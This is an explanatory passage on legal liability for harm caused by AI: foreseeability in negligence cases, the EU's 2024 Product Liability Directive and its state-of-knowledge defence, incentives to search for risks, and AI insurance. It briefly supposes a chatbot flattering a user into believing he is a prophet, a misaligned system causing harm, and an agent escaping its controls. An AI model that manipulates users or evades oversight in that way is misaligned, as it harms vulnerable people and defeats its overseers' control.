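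The exact way the harm happens matters much less than whether that kind of harm was foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went exploring with one of the lamps, which fell into the hole and exploded. The younger boy, aged eight, was severely burned. The House of Lords held the Post Office liable because, although nobody could have foreseen an explosion, it was obvious that a child might burn himself on a lamp.

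Liability can depend on how broadly a court describes the foreseeable harm. In *Jolley v Sutton*, a council had left a rotten boat on its land, and two teenagers jacked it up to repair it. The boat fell on one of them and paralysed him. The Court of Appeal thought the council could have foreseen only that children would fall through the planks, and rejected his claim. In 2000 the House of Lords described the foreseeable harm more broadly, as injury to children meddling with the boat, and the boy won.

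This is a particular problem with a general-purpose model. If a snake-identification app makes a mistake, the natural description of the harm is a snake bite. A chatbot has no such obvious harm, so lawyers can argue for many descriptions. Suppose that in early 2023 a man talked to a chatbot for weeks, came to believe he was a prophet and injured himself:

| Description of the harm | Foreseeable in early 2023? |
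|---|---|
| A user suffers an injury after relying on a chatbot | Yes |
| A vulnerable user becomes mentally ill | Probably, given Weizenbaum's warning in 1976 |
| Weeks of flattery convince a healthy man that he is a prophet | Arguably not |

*Hughes* supports using the broader descriptions, at least for physical injury. The man would still have to show that a careful developer would have done more to protect him, and that the chatbot caused his injury. Courts are more reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses. In Britain, a group of legal experts has drafted a statement on how existing law applies to AI. It will cover both chatbots that make false statements and professionals who use AI, according to SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms*.

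Even strict liability can depend on foresight. In *Cambridge Water* (1994), solvent from a tannery had seeped into the ground and contaminated a water company's borehole over a mile away. The House of Lords held that strict liability for dangerous things escaping from land covers only foreseeable kinds of damage, so the tannery did not have to pay.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

European law has made manufacturers strictly liable for defective products since the 1980s. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the old rules and expressly includes software. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the old rules, so both systems will apply for about ten years, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

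Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they don't use only for work, or the loss or corruption of data that they don't use for work at all. A company such as Hugging Face could not use the directive to recover the cost of a break-in, and a person could not use it to claim for a job offer lost because of a faulty screening model.

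Bad advice from a chatbot is a harder case. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that cloud software counts as a product but information, such as the content of an e-book, does not. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A developer might argue that its chatbot's answers are information too. The stronger argument is probably that the software producing those answers is defective, but courts have not settled this.

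### The state-of-knowledge defence

Under the directive, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Lawyers call this the development risk defence. It does not cover defects that the manufacturer could have foreseen but didn't. The EU's highest court held in 1997, under the old directive, that the test is the most advanced accessible knowledge, even if the manufacturer and its industry were unaware of it.

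Knowing about a risk in general may be enough to defeat the defence. In 2001 the English High Court heard claims from 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. The blood services knew that some donations carried the virus but had no way to tell which. The judge ruled that the defence did not cover a known risk, even if nobody could detect the defect in a particular product. A Dutch court had reached the opposite result over HIV in 1999. On the English approach, a developer could not use the defence for fabricated facts in a chatbot's answers, because language models are widely known to produce them. The developer would have a better case with something like emergent misalignment before 2025, though a claimant could reply that anyone who ran the right test could have discovered the defect.

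Under the old directive, the relevant knowledge was what was available when the product went on sale. The new directive also includes knowledge that becomes available while the manufacturer controls the product, and being able to supply updates counts as control. Suppose a company launches a chatbot in 2027, researchers discover a dangerous defect in 2028, and the chatbot injures someone in 2029. On the most natural reading, the company could not defend itself by showing that nobody knew of the defect in 2027 if it still ran the chatbot and could have fixed it. A developer that published its model's weights might argue that it no longer controlled the copies people had downloaded.

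Member states may keep existing laws that deny manufacturers this defence. They can also introduce new limits, but only for specific categories of products, in the public interest and in proportion to the aim. Several states limited the defence under the old directive, as *The Economic and Legal Bases of the Development Risk Defence* and Fondazione Rosselli's *Study on the economic impact of development risk clause* describe. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports some of the plans under the new one:

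| Member state | Limit on the defence | Progress with the new law |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | Not available for any product | Draft |
| Luxembourg | Not available for any product under the old law | None known |
| Hungary | Limited for medicines used as instructed | Adopted in December 2025 |
| Germany | Not available for genetically engineered products | Published in October 2026 |
| France | Not available for products from the human body under the old law | First steps |
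| Spain | Not available for medicines and food under the old law | None known |

*EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) lists nine states that have chosen to keep the defence, some with exceptions for particular sectors. None of the limits in the table is specific to AI, but those in Finland and Luxembourg are broad enough to cover it.

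Many countries missed the 9 December 2026 deadline for passing the new rules into national law. In the summer, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 with drafts, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany published its law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). In November, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) still listed Lithuania as unfinished and reported no significant progress in 13 countries. The delay matters because victims generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has passed it into law.

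Britain may take a similar approach. In October 2026, the Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation proposed treating software and AI systems as products while keeping the existing defences, with updates for digital products.

### Paying companies to look

Strict liability can make it worthwhile for companies to look for harms nobody has foreseen, although it can't deter a specific harm that nobody has imagined. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this incentive in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). A company that must pay for all the harm it causes also gains the full benefit of finding a danger early, so it has the right incentive to investigate.

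Suppose a search would turn up a serious hazard with probability $p$. The hazard would cause a loss $L$ if nobody found it, and fixing it would cost $F$. The search is worth its cost $K$ if

$p(L - F) > K$

If there is a 5% chance that the hazard exists and a 40% chance that the search finds it, $p$ is 2%. With a loss of \$500 million and a \$20 million fix, the company should be willing to spend up to \$9.6 million on the search.

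Under a negligence rule that excuses unforeseen harm, a company would pay nothing for harm from a hazard it never looked for. If it looked and found the hazard, it would have to fix it or risk a lawsuit, so it would save money by not looking. Shavell pointed out that negligence can still encourage research if courts consider what the company should have found out as well as what it knew. But a judge would then have to decide how much research was reasonable for a danger nobody had described, which is difficult even in hindsight.

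Strict liability can affect how widely a company releases a product. A developer that expects to pay for unforeseen harm has a reason to start with fewer users, even if it can't predict what that harm will be. This incentive works only if managers believe such harm is likely enough to plan for.

The state-of-knowledge defence weakens both effects. If only the developer has the staff and computers to find a certain defect, its own research may determine what anyone can discover, so it might preserve its defence by not doing that research. More than 20 years ago, in a study for the European Commission called *Analysis of the Economic Impact of the Development Risk Clause*, Alaimo, Alessi and colleagues proposed holding producers liable for development risks if they had been negligent in assessing them. Companies that hardly looked for defects would then be liable, though courts would again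 have to judge whether a company had searched well enough.

### Bankruptcy, innovation and missing records

A company can't pay out more than it owns. If a developer worth \$10 billion takes a one-in-1,000 chance of causing \$1 trillion of damage, the expected harm is \$1 billion, but its own expected loss is at most \$10 million. Liability is therefore least effective at preventing the largest disasters.

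In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes strict liability for training and deploying advanced AI, compulsory insurance, and extra damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose a misaligned system causes \$100 million of harm, and the same failure had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a \$1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of the catastrophe was another \$100 million, so a court would add that amount to the damages. The developer would then pay for the extreme risk before a catastrophe could bankrupt it.

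This is a clever answer for dangers that cause small accidents before large ones, as an agent that escapes its controls might. But the court needs some estimate of how likely the catastrophe is, and the approach does nothing about hazards that cause no small accidents first, such as the damage CFCs did to the ozone layer.

Critics often object that strict liability discourages innovation. Alaimo and colleagues predicted that abolishing the defence would lead to less radical innovation and basic research, but they admitted that sound evidence was very hard to collect. They relied on theory, case studies and surveys of companies, which have an interest in keeping the defence. They found that insurance prices did not differ between countries with different versions of the rule, but this is only weak evidence against the objection, because most large companies sell across Europe.

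By the mid-1980s, lawsuits had driven most American makers of whooping-cough vaccine out of the market. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a fund that compensates people for vaccine injuries without proof of fault. Manufacturers pay for it through a small tax on each dose. The new EU directive lets member states use similar funds when nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent, which could help people harmed by defects that nobody could have discovered. Germany's consumer federation told a hearing in Berlin that such a fund should not use public money (Deutscher Bundestag, *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet*, 2026). A fund spreads the cost, but it gives each developer little reason to be careful unless riskier developers pay more.

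Liability can also discourage companies from writing down what they find, since an engineer's worried email may become evidence against her employer. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and they presume that the product is defective if the company refuses. Germany's new law extends disclosure to third parties, such as suppliers, but without that presumption. Disclosure orders don't help if nobody wrote the findings down, but regulators can require companies to keep certain records, or protect some investigations from use in court. American law, for instance, bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in claims for damages, which makes it easier for investigators to be candid.

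### What insurers did about AI

Compulsory insurance works only if insurers are willing to sell it. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies. Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to any actual or alleged use of AI, but AIG said it had no immediate plans to apply its exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

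Other insurers were selling cover for AI at the same time. In 2025 underwriters at Lloyd's of London began backing policies from a start-up called Armilla, which pay out if a chatbot performs significantly worse than it did when the customer bought the policy. The insurer can measure the risk of that failure beforehand and limit the payout.

Insurers especially fear many claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of a \$1 million loss. It expects 100 claims a year, or \$100 million. If the losses are independent, the total will usually be between \$80 million and \$120 million, so the insurer can charge each company a little over \$10,000. If all 10,000 companies use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the expected loss is still \$100 million a year, but in one year out of 100 the insurer owes \$10 billion.

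Insurers may be excluding AI because they cannot tell how many losses one fault could cause, so the exclusions do not show that they think AI is especially dangerous. In the mid-20th century, insurers sold general liability policies that ended up covering asbestos diseases nobody had priced in, and the claims helped bring Lloyd's close to collapse around 1990. Underwriters can price the scenarios they are given, but a policy without an exclusion may also cover events that no scenario included.

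Alaimo and colleagues had expected this difficulty, concluding that there would be no insurance market for development risks in the industries where those risks were highest. A law that required AI developers to insure against every possible harm might therefore stop them operating, unless it limited the cover they needed or the government took on part of the risk.

American nuclear law requires each reactor site to have \$500 million of private insurance. If an accident causes more damage than that covers, all the operators contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to roughly \$16 billion. Operators have a reason to watch each other's safety because they share the bill. AI developers could form a similar pool without agreeing on what kind of accident to expect, but they would have to agree on how much each should pay, and victims or taxpayers would bear any losses above the limit.
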